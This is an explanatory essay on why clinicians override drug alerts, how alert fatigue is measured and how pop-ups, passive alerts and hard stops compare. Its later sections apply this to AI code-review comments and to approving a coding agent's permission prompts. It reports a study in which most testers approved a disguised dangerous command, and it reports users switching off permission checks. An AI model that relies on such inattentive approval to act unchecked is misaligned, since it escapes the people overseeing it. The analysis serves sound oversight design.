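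### What the rate hides

Like an acceptance rate, an override rate can look right even when the individual decisions are wrong. A doctor who dismissed 92% of the 1,080 alerts in the example without reading them would heed only seven or eight of the 90 true ones.

Expert reviewers would count about 92% of the careless doctor's overrides as appropriate because nearly all the alerts were false, so reviewing overrides would not clearly expose the problem. The share of true alerts that a doctor heeds is a better measure. It is about 8% for the careless doctor and 100% for one who judges every alert correctly. To calculate it, reviewers have to examine the alerts that doctors accepted as well as the ones they overrode.

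A lower override rate can also accompany worse decisions. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already removed many unimportant warnings, and doctors accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. These practices had a much lower override rate than the Seoul department, where nearly all overrides were justified, but almost a third of the overrides in the sample were judged inappropriate. That share might be smaller among clinicians who overrode less often.

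Judgements about whether an override was appropriate are uncertain. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, including the one by Slight and colleagues and another by several of the same researchers. Both covered outpatient care from 2009 to 2011, and in both, doctors overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate in the study by Slight and colleagues, but only 12% in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so the gap probably comes from differences in the studies' criteria or in the overrides they sampled.

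Overrides are hard to review because a doctor who overrides an alert may still follow part of its advice. Poly and colleagues found that "will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding. For example, verapamil, a heart drug, can raise the level of digoxin in the blood. A doctor who overrides a warning about this pair and then checks the patient's digoxin level has taken much of the precaution the warning was meant to prompt. The alert log looks the same if the doctor enters "will monitor" but forgets the test.

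*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 283 of those overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, in 188 that they would review the chart, in 179 that they would talk to the patient, and in 11 that they would order a different dose. So in 89% of the overrides, the doctor said they would do something about the problem, though this doesn't prove that they did.

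Inappropriate overrides seem to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. In one intensive care study that Poly and colleagues summarise, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Differences between the patients may explain some of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that the reviewers' judgements were meaningful. A hospital that reports only its total override rate does not show how many of its overrides were inappropriate.

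### Measuring alert fatigue

Hospitals often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts because they receive too many or irrelevant ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* includes elevated override rates in its definition of fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* rejects equating the two, since an override may also reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. The PPV calculation supports the second view, because even an attentive doctor with no alert fatigue would override 92% of the alerts in the example.

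Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews to collect the definitions of alert fatigue that researchers use in practice. Only one review gave an operational definition, meaning a stated criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present, and that review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

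Ray and colleagues propose to measure fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. The baseline matters because a team that has always responded badly may be poorly trained rather than tired. The fall has to last because a busy winter could lower the rate for a few weeks. They present the measure as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

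The rate of appropriate responses has a weakness when most alerts are false, because correctly overriding a false alert counts as an appropriate response. If doctors who had judged every alert in the example correctly began to override all of them, their rate would fall only from 100% to 92%, even though they would be overriding every true alert. Calculating the rate separately for true alerts would avoid this problem.

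Ray and colleagues also argue that if doctors were simply tired of alerts and dismissed them indiscriminately, override rates should be similar for every type of alert. They point out that the rates differed in the outpatient study in which only 12% of interaction overrides were judged appropriate. The table gives that study's results for six types of alert, as Poly and colleagues report them. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

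| Type of alert | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 37 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, but their allergy overrides were wrong far less often. Someone who used override rates to decide which of these alerts to worry about first would mistakenly choose the allergy alerts.

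The differences in the table are good evidence against indiscriminate dismissal of alerts, but they do not rule out fatigue that builds up separately for each type. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can make overriding a habit, and a doctor could easily form that habit for allergy alerts but still read duplicate-drug alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, however, some clinicians reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

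The right remedy depends on why doctors override alerts. If they dismiss interaction alerts out of fatigue, showing fewer should help. If they underestimate how dangerous the interactions are, Ray and colleagues suggest that the alert should show the severity more clearly. Removing alerts could then make matters worse, since some of them would have been correct.

### Showing only high-risk alerts

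A Dutch trial tested what happens when doctors see fewer, more relevant alerts. Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, led the trial in nine intensive care units (*Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests*, Healthcare Purchasing News, 2024). Intensive care doctors and pharmacists first reviewed the potential interaction alerts and judged only 62% of them clinically relevant, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The adapted software then showed alerts only for combinations the experts considered high-risk.

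The units switched to the adapted software one after another, in random order, between September 2018 and September 2019. This let the researchers compare patients before and after each switch while allowing for changes over time. They counted how often the 9,887 patients in the study received a high-risk combination.

Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch and 26.2 afterwards, a drop of 26%. Much of that drop came from differences between the patients and units. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated a reduction of 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Healthcare Purchasing News also reports that doctors monitored patients better when they could not avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

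The trial can't quite show that doctors paid more attention once the irrelevant alerts were gone, because only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand. The new software shortened the list of alerts in those five units but introduced alerts in the other four, so some of the benefit may have come from having alerts at all. The result is still encouraging for hospitals that want to cut their alerts, since showing only the high-risk ones did not lead to more dangerous combinations.

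A high-risk drug combination does not always injure the patient, and it is much less certain that interaction alerts prevent injuries. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts changed prescribing modestly, but the odds of a harmful interaction fell by only 14%, with a confidence interval from a 44% fall to a 34% rise. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, which covers all kinds of drug alert, is more favourable and finds moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted systems reduce both errors and injuries.

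### Why people reject alerts but follow wrong advice

Clinicians override about 80% of interaction alerts, yet people in the experiments followed between 14% and 64% of wrong recommendations. The timing of the advice explains much of this apparent contradiction, in which one group looks too sceptical and the other too trusting.

A drug alert appears unasked, after the doctor has chosen a drug and entered the order. Accepting the alert means reopening the decision and perhaps finding another drug, while overriding it lets the doctor carry on. A suggested diagnosis appears while the person is still deciding, so accepting it finishes the task and rejecting it means more work. People who just want to get on with the job will therefore reject the alert and accept the diagnosis.

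A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* dismissed an alert about updating the patient's resuscitation status because of its timing. The alert appeared whenever the clinician opened a chart, and the clinician explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". The alert may have been correct, but it interrupted other work.

This explanation also fits the dermatologists. They gave their ratings before seeing the AI's and seldom changed them afterward, though their expertise may be part of the reason.

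Timing is only part of the explanation. The students in the prescribing experiment also saw alerts about drugs they were already due to prescribe, and they still followed most of the false ones. But they hadn't chosen the drugs themselves, so they had less reason to defend them, and the researchers had told them to expect accurate alerts. A hospital doctor who has seen hundreds of false alerts has learned to expect inaccurate ones. So a doctor's response to an alert probably depends on both whether they already have a plan and how often similar alerts have been right.

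Agents advise engineers both before and after the engineers have made a plan. An engineer who asks an agent why a service is down has no plan yet, like a clinician receiving a suggested diagnosis. When an agent comments on code the engineer has already written, the engineer has a plan to defend. We should expect the same engineer to trust the diagnosis more than the comment, even if the agent is equally accurate at both.

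### Warnings and comments about code

The closest engineering counterpart to a drug alert is a warning from a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it and lists possible faults, such as a value that might be missing when the program needs it. Like a drug alert, the warning appears without the programmer asking for it, after the code is written. The same PPV calculation applies, so a high dismissal rate doesn't prove carelessness any more than a high override rate does. The dismissal rate would be informative if the team sorted the warnings by type and checked a sample of each.

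AI review comments are similar, except that they can be about almost anything, from a security hole to a variable name. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* examined 54,713 such comments on public projects and counted those that developers had marked as resolved. Other researchers measured different things, and their results vary widely.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Comments by GitHub Copilot that somebody marked as resolved | 72.9% |
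| Comments by Cursor that somebody marked as resolved | 67.2% |
| Comments by Codex that somebody marked as resolved | 54.8% |
| Valid comments by various AI tools that led to a code change | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| AI-written fixes at Meta that programmers accepted, out of those they saw | 21.2% |
| AI-written fixes at Bloomberg that programmers accepted | 74.6% |

The figures for code changes come from *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), which also found that 60% of valid comments by human reviewers led to a change. The study's tools are now old, and newer ones may do better. But part of the gap between 19% and 73% must come from how the figures are defined, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing code.

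Acceptance rates depend heavily on the denominator. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a system at Meta that wrote fixes for human reviewers' comments. Programmers accepted 21.2% of the fixes they saw, but accepted fixes covered only 10.5% of all the comments that called for one, because programmers did not see a fix for every comment. Acceptance also depends on who sees the fixes and when. Bloomberg showed its fixes to the engineers who knew the code best, while they were already working on it, and *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) notes that such conditions strongly favour acceptance.

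A resolved comment is also weak evidence that the problem is gone. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a program that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The programmer's first repair rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A second repair rejects zero too, but a later change to another part of the program lets it through again. Marking the comment as resolved would have been wrong after the first repair, and after the second it would have been accurate only until the later change.

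Alenezi tested several ways of judging resolution on 441 cases of this sort. One simple rule counted a comment as resolved once the line it referred to had changed. This rule was wrong in nearly three-quarters of the checks where the problem remained. The cases were small programs written for the test, so we can't infer from this result how often real comments go unaddressed.

Errors also occur in the other direction. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* counted 114 replies that accepted a comment, all on comments still marked as unresolved only because the developer had not clicked the button. In another 112 of the 470 discussions in the sample, the developer explained that the code was deliberately written that way, often for a reason the agent could not see. These resemble alerts about a drug interaction that the doctor already knows about and has planned for. Only about 7% of all unresolved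 comments had a reply, so nobody knows why developers left the rest.

The best predictor of whether a comment was resolved was whether it included a code change the developer could apply directly. Developers acted less often on long and complicated comments. Ready-made changes may have been better advice, but they were also easier to accept. Acceptance rates probably measure convenience as well as quality, so a company that rewarded its AI reviewer for a high acceptance rate might get comments that are easy to accept instead of important ones.

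### Approving permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

An approval means going along with the software, while an override means going against it. Claude Code's users went along with it 97% of the time, and clinicians went along with interaction alerts about 20% of the time.

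As with override rates, nobody can judge approval rates without knowing how many of the prompts were dangerous. Most commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who blocks every dangerous command and a user who blocks none would then have approval rates only a tenth of a percentage point apart, if they treated all other prompts the same.

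Anthropic therefore tested people with a command known to be dangerous. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. An automatic check that Anthropic developed to replace the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

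The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is close to the measure of fatigue that Ray and colleagues propose, but it covers a single session rather than a lasting change. It has the advantage of counting only the prompts that people should have rejected. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

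Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the problem. The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands at the beginning, when they were fresh. Fewer prompts might have prevented the rejection rate from dropping from 17% to 5%, but something else must account for the initial approvals. The testers may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared because they weren't working on their own code. An engineer whose own database was at risk would probably be more careful, though we don't know by how much.

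Anthropic sells the product whose automatic check performed better, and it used the results to justify making that check the default in August 2026. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that constant requests for approval do not keep people safe, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

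The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. By the reasoning of Ray and colleagues, this counts against the idea that users have become indifferent to everything the agent asks. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to understand, and users usually have opinions about them. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for improvements, so the 39% does not mean that two plans in five were bad.

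Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much independence users give its agents. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with 750 or more sessions, the share was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*.

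This could reflect growing trust, growing fatigue or neither. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of Anthropic's text, notes that the product asked for approval of every action unless users changed the settings. Some users may have wanted the agent to act more independently from the start but taken a while to change the settings. People who go on to use an agent 750 times may also have trusted it more from the start than others did.

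Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Some seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looked wrong. That may be a better use of their time, but it works only if they notice the problem before the agent does something they cannot undo.

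Approval rates cover only the prompts that people still see. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If the most trusting users switch the prompts off, the approval rate among everyone else could fall even as people overall check less of what the agent does.

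## Interruptive alerts, passive alerts and hard stops

An organisation that wants people to heed a warning can make it harder to ignore. The table lists four designs that hospitals use, from least to most forceful, with similar designs from engineering.

| Design | What the user has to do | Engineering counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | Nothing | A warning underlined in a code editor, or an entry in a log |
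| Dismissible pop-up | Click once | A permission prompt |
| Pop-up needing a reason | Choose or type a justification | An emergency override that records why the engineer used it |
| Hard stop | Change the order, or find someone to release it | A failing build check, or a colleague's mandatory approval |

Both kinds of pop-up are interruptive alerts. A more forceful design should lead people to follow more of the advice, but some of that advice will be wrong, and the interruption takes time even when the advice is right.

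### A pop-up compared with an icon

The clearest comparison of a pop-up with a passive alert comes from neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, used a statistical model that estimates a patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. Some neurological diseases raise this risk, but the clinics did not routinely ask every patient about suicide.

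When a patient with an estimated risk of 2% or more checked in, the software chose at random how to alert the clinician. In about half of these visits, a window suggesting a suicide risk assessment popped up, and an icon appeared in the panel that summarises the patient's record. In the other visits, only the icon appeared, with the words "elevated suicide risk score". Clinicians who moved the cursor over the icon saw the same window.

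Over six months, 596 of 7,732 visits met the threshold. Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 121 of the 289 visits with a pop-up (42%) and in 12 of the 307 with only an icon (4%), so the pop-up made them about 11 times as likely to do so. Walsh and colleagues describe the increase as 18-fold, but that is the odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the rates.

The researchers found a written assessment after only 63 of the 121 decisions to assess a patient in the pop-up group, compared with 11 of the 12 in the icon group. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have clicked "yes" just to close the window. Counting only written assessments, the rates were 22% in the pop-up group and 4% in the icon group. By this measure, the pop-up still had a large effect, but about half as large as the effect measured by clicks.

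Clinicians had recorded assessments in 8% of similar visits a year earlier, when there was no alert. The icon group's lower rate may be partly an artefact, because the trial recorded a decision only if the clinician clicked in the alert, whereas the researchers found the earlier assessments by searching the notes for certain phrases. But the more forceful pop-ups may also have caused omission errors in the icon group. The same clinicians saw pop-ups for some high-risk patients and not for others, so they may have come to take the absence of a pop-up as a sign that the patient was safe.

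No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the following 30 days. The trial shows that the pop-up changed what clinicians did, but it was too small to show whether the pop-up helped patients. The absence of attempts also casts doubt on the model. The average estimated risk was a little over 3%, so if the model had been well calibrated, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide. The hospital's records may be missing some attempts, but probably not 19. Most of the extra assessments were probably of patients in little danger, which is tolerable only because an assessment takes a few questions.

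### When a passive alert is enough

Randomised comparisons of this kind are rare. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a doctor is prescribing. Twelve were randomised trials of interruptive alerts, and eight of those found that prescribing improved. None of the randomised trials tested passive alerts.

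Four less rigorous studies tested only passive alerts, and all four reported better prescribing. They compared prescribing before and after the hospital introduced the alert, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the improvement. Across the review, 89% of the non-randomised studies reported a benefit, compared with 62% of the randomised trials, which suggests that weaker designs make alerts look better than they are. Only 11 of the 69 studies measured what happened to patients.

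The University of Iowa's hospital replaced a pop-up with a passive alert. The pop-up appeared when at least two of a patient's drugs had been on hold for more than 48 hours, in case the doctor had forgotten to restart them. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) compares the six months before the change with the six months after. Clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305. The median hold went from 81.5 hours to 85.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and staff did not report more safety problems with drugs on hold.

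Doctors seldom clicked on the passive alert. Although they had clicked on the pop-up three times per hospital stay, it had done little or nothing to reduce how long patients went without their drugs. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out a small effect, but a small effect would hardly justify so many interruptions.

The pop-up may have mattered more at Vanderbilt because it gave clinicians new information. They were seeing patients about tremors or memory loss and might not have thought about suicide. The doctors in Iowa had usually put the drugs on hold themselves or were working with the person who had, so they probably knew why.

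Hospitals can also make an alert less disruptive by changing when it appears. *Right Idea, Wrong Time* (2025) describes a health system that moved its HIV screening reminder to when clinicians were ordering laboratory tests. The reminder then appeared 87% less often, yet monthly screening orders rose from 3,561 to 4,547. This was also a before-and-after comparison, but it is good evidence that a hospital can interrupt clinicians much less without losing the benefit.

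### Requiring a response or a reason

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested whether clinicians are less likely to ignore an alert if they have to respond to it. The alerts were about prescribing warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, together with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which increase the risk of bleeding in patients taking warfarin. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a custom alert that required a response or the passive alert that came with the hospital's commercial ordering software.

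Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of the custom alerts (114 of 464), which required a response, and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). The confidence interval includes both a moderate benefit and a moderate harm from the custom alert, but there is no sign that requiring a response helped. Clinicians can click on a response without reconsidering the order.

The passive alert in this trial did far better than the icon at Vanderbilt. It concerned a drug the doctor was ordering at that moment, and the doctor could follow the advice by leaving the drug out. At Vanderbilt, following the advice meant starting a difficult conversation unrelated to the reason for the visit.

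Asking doctors why they are overriding an alert adds a little more friction. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies of drug alerts, excluding hard stops. Many of the pop-ups required a reason, ranked warnings by risk or offered a shortcut for correcting the order. None of these features appeared to make doctors accept more advice, though the studies were too few and too varied to rule out an effect.

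Hussain and colleagues found that doctors accepted 39% of the advice from pop-ups and 62% of the advice that reached them in other ways. This difference isn't evidence for passive alerts, because none of the seven other systems used them. Four sent the alert to a pharmacist, who advised the doctor; two used fax or post; and one checked prescriptions only when the doctor asked. A pharmacist can discard irrelevant warnings before they reach the doctor, so the advice that came through pharmacists was probably better.

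The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are not reliable evidence of what they do next. In the primary care study by Slight and colleagues, which Hussain and colleagues cite, doctors often said they were overriding an alert because they would monitor the patient. The researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of those cases.

Counting clicks can also make an alert look less effective than it is. In a pilot study at the University of Michigan, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024), pop-ups warned doctors about unsuitable prescriptions for two newer anti-clotting drugs. Most of the warnings were for doses that were too low or too high. Doctors changed or cancelled 83 of 243 prescriptions (34%), but they made only 53 of those changes by clicking in the alert, so counting clicks would have given a rate of 22%. Where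 Hussain and colleagues could compare the two methods, searching the chart for later changes gave acceptance rates about twice as high as counting clicks. Some of those later changes might have happened without the alert, so the true effect probably lies between the two rates.

Only 16 of the Michigan alerts were false alarms caused by incomplete data, yet doctors left 160 prescriptions unchanged. Some doctors may have had good clinical reasons for departing from the label. Still, the result suggests that an accurate, interruptive alert is not enough to make most doctors change an order.

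### The near hard stop in Philadelphia

In the same period, Strom and other colleagues tested a much more forceful alert at two hospitals in Philadelphia. It targeted orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop". The alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

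The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the near hard stop or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The desired response was not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of the alerts with the near hard stop (111 of 194) and 13.5% with the usual practice (20 of 148).

The ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the near hard stop was so obviously better that denying it to the comparison group would be wrong. After about six months, the board ended the trial because the near hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two of whom had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

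Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients was harmed. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as telling the Wall Street Journal that the stop "actually hurt people".

Clinicians with the near hard stop gave up 111 orders. At the comparison group's rate, they would have given up about 26, so the near hard stop prevented about 85 orders. It also delayed treatment for four patients, or one delay for every 21 orders prevented. Whether preventing those orders justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 combinations would have caused serious bleeding.

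The measure of success was also flawed, because it would have counted a doctor who gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed as giving the desired response. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, and Strom notes that this is sometimes right, as it is for some patients with HIV. An alert that stopped every order for the combination would have had a perfect score and done more harm.

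### Interrupting only for the most serious warnings

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, designed AI Consult, a language-model system that interrupts only when it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the model checks it in the background. The system shows a green tick if the model finds no problem and a yellow bell, which the officer can ignore, for a moderate concern. For a serious concern, it shows a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

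In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and they often did not act on correct advice.

The developers had to decide what should count as serious. At first, red pop-ups appeared too often for missing details in the patient's history, because a complete history would have required a drastic change in how the clinics kept notes. They relaxed this rule but kept the red warning for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. They also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one pop-up triggered another check, which could produce another pop-up while the officer was still typing.

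Penda gave the system to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest to see which warnings they would have received. The analysis covered 39,849 visits. At first the pop-ups made little difference, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then made the system faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the pop-ups and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

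Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 4% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult in the first month, a difference that could have been chance, and 13% fewer after that. The pop-up made clinicians look at the warning, but they seem to have needed other help before they acted on it. Penda made several changes at about the same time, so the study can't show which mattered most.

The physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last check of the treatment showed a green tick, compared with 68% where it was red. Penda added the tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear. It solved that problem, but an officer who takes the tick as a clearance could easily make an omission error.

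OpenAI funded this study and helped to analyse it. Researchers from outside OpenAI and Penda led a second trial, and some Penda staff took part. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms or an emergency referral. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the system, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more.

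The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. An expert panel did judge that clinicians with AI Consult recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. As with the suicide-risk alert, the effect on clinicians' work was clearer than any effect on patients.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. It considered the advice definitely or mostly appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. Clinicians therefore did not fully follow good advice in at least 723 cases. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. For these warnings, failing to use good advice was a much bigger problem than following bad advice.

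### When an interruption is worth it

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to turn a passive alert into a pop-up. Let *r* be the rise in the share of recommendations that people follow, *p* the chance that a recommendation is right, *B* the benefit of following a right one, *H* the harm of following a wrong one and *C* the cost of the interruption. The average gain per alert is

gain = *r* × (*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*) − *C*

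*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a study that gives a rough value for *C*. Clinicians at one large health system spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 interruptive alerts, or just under five seconds per alert. This excludes the time they needed to remember what they were doing before the alert.

For the red warnings from AI Consult, *p* is about 96% if we leave out the neutral ones. Suppose that a pop-up makes clinicians follow 20 percentage points more of the advice, and that following a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as following a right one does good. The gain is then

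0.20 × (0.96 × *B* − 0.04 × 5*B*) − 5 seconds ≈ 0.15 × *B* − 5 seconds

The pop-up is worthwhile if following a correct recommendation is worth more than about 34 seconds of a clinician's time, as it surely is when doing so prevents a serious treatment error. Even if wrong advice did 20 times as much harm as correct advice did good, the pop-up would do slightly more good than harm, not counting the interruption.

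The drug alerts from the Seoul emergency department had a PPV of 7.3%. Under the same assumptions about harm, making doctors follow more of those alerts would do more harm than good, even without counting the burden of the interruptions. Breaking even would require the benefit of following a correct alert to be about 13 times the harm of following a wrong one.

The formula assumes that interrupting people raises the rates at which they follow right and wrong recommendations by the same amount. This is probably too pessimistic for a dismissible pop-up, because a doctor who stops to read a false alert will often recognise it as false. It may be too optimistic for a hard stop. If a doctor follows 90% of right warnings and 10% of wrong ones, a hard stop that nobody overrode would raise both figures to 100%, adding 10 percentage points for the right warnings and 90 for the wrong ones. A hard stop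 therefore does less good and more harm when people are better at judging warnings.

A hard stop makes most sense when the warning is almost always right, or when people are bad at judging it. It also helps if someone can release the block quickly.

The people who decide whether an alert should interrupt clinicians often don't have to respond to it themselves. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital, including clinicians and members of the committees that approve alerts. The clinicians wanted the amount of interruption to match the danger. Committee members described pressure to add pop-ups after a safety incident, or for fear that a regulator would criticise the hospital if somebody missed something. Changing an existing pop-up could take months. One technical staff member considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. The interviews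 can't show how common these views are, since only four of about 444 clinicians responded to the first invitation.

### Prompts, build checks and approvals

The Vanderbilt pop-up's success is a poor argument for asking engineers to approve everything an agent does. The pop-up appeared in about one visit in 27 and gave clinicians information they probably didn't have. A prompt before every command usually concerns a step in a task the engineer has just assigned, so it is more like the Iowa pop-up about drugs that doctors had deliberately put on hold. A prompt that appeared only when an agent was about to delete data or touch a system unrelated to the task would be more likely to give the engineer new information.

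The painkiller trial suggests that a required click does not make people think. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even though the prompt had stopped their work. Making approval take more effort might help more. Some online services, for example, make users type the name of a database before deleting it, which is similar to the near hard stop in Philadelphia. Such prompts should be rare, since people who have to type a name 20 times a day will soon do it automatically.

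The lesson about timing probably applies to engineers too. Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable changing it. An engineer has more freedom to change course when an agent proposes a plan than when it is halfway through the work. This may be one reason Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual commands.

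A failing build check is a true hard stop, because the programmer can't merge the change until the check passes. This hard stop avoids most of the trouble seen in Philadelphia, because the programmer can usually see what failed and correct it, and customers can keep using the old version until then. The check is also more likely to be right than a drug alert, because it reports what happened when the code ran instead of predicting what might happen to a patient.

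The exception is a flaky test, which fails at random. Programmers often rerun flaky tests until they pass, and may then do the same with a test that has found a real fault. A team would do better to repair a flaky test, or to show its result as a passive warning until someone repairs it.

Comments from AI reviewers would also make poor hard stops. Developers often reply that a comment is wrong or that they wrote the code that way on purpose. If every comment blocked the change, developers would have to satisfy the reviewer even when their code was right, just as a hard stop can block a doctor whose order is correct. A team could block changes only for narrow kinds of comment that have proved reliable, such as warnings about a password left in the code.

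Delays from mandatory approval by a colleague matter more during an outage, when customers are also waiting, than on an ordinary day, when the engineer can work on something else. Suppose approval takes 15 minutes, a proposed fix has a 10% chance of making the outage an hour longer, and the approver would catch half of the bad fixes. On average, requiring approval would then prevent three minutes of downtime and add 15.

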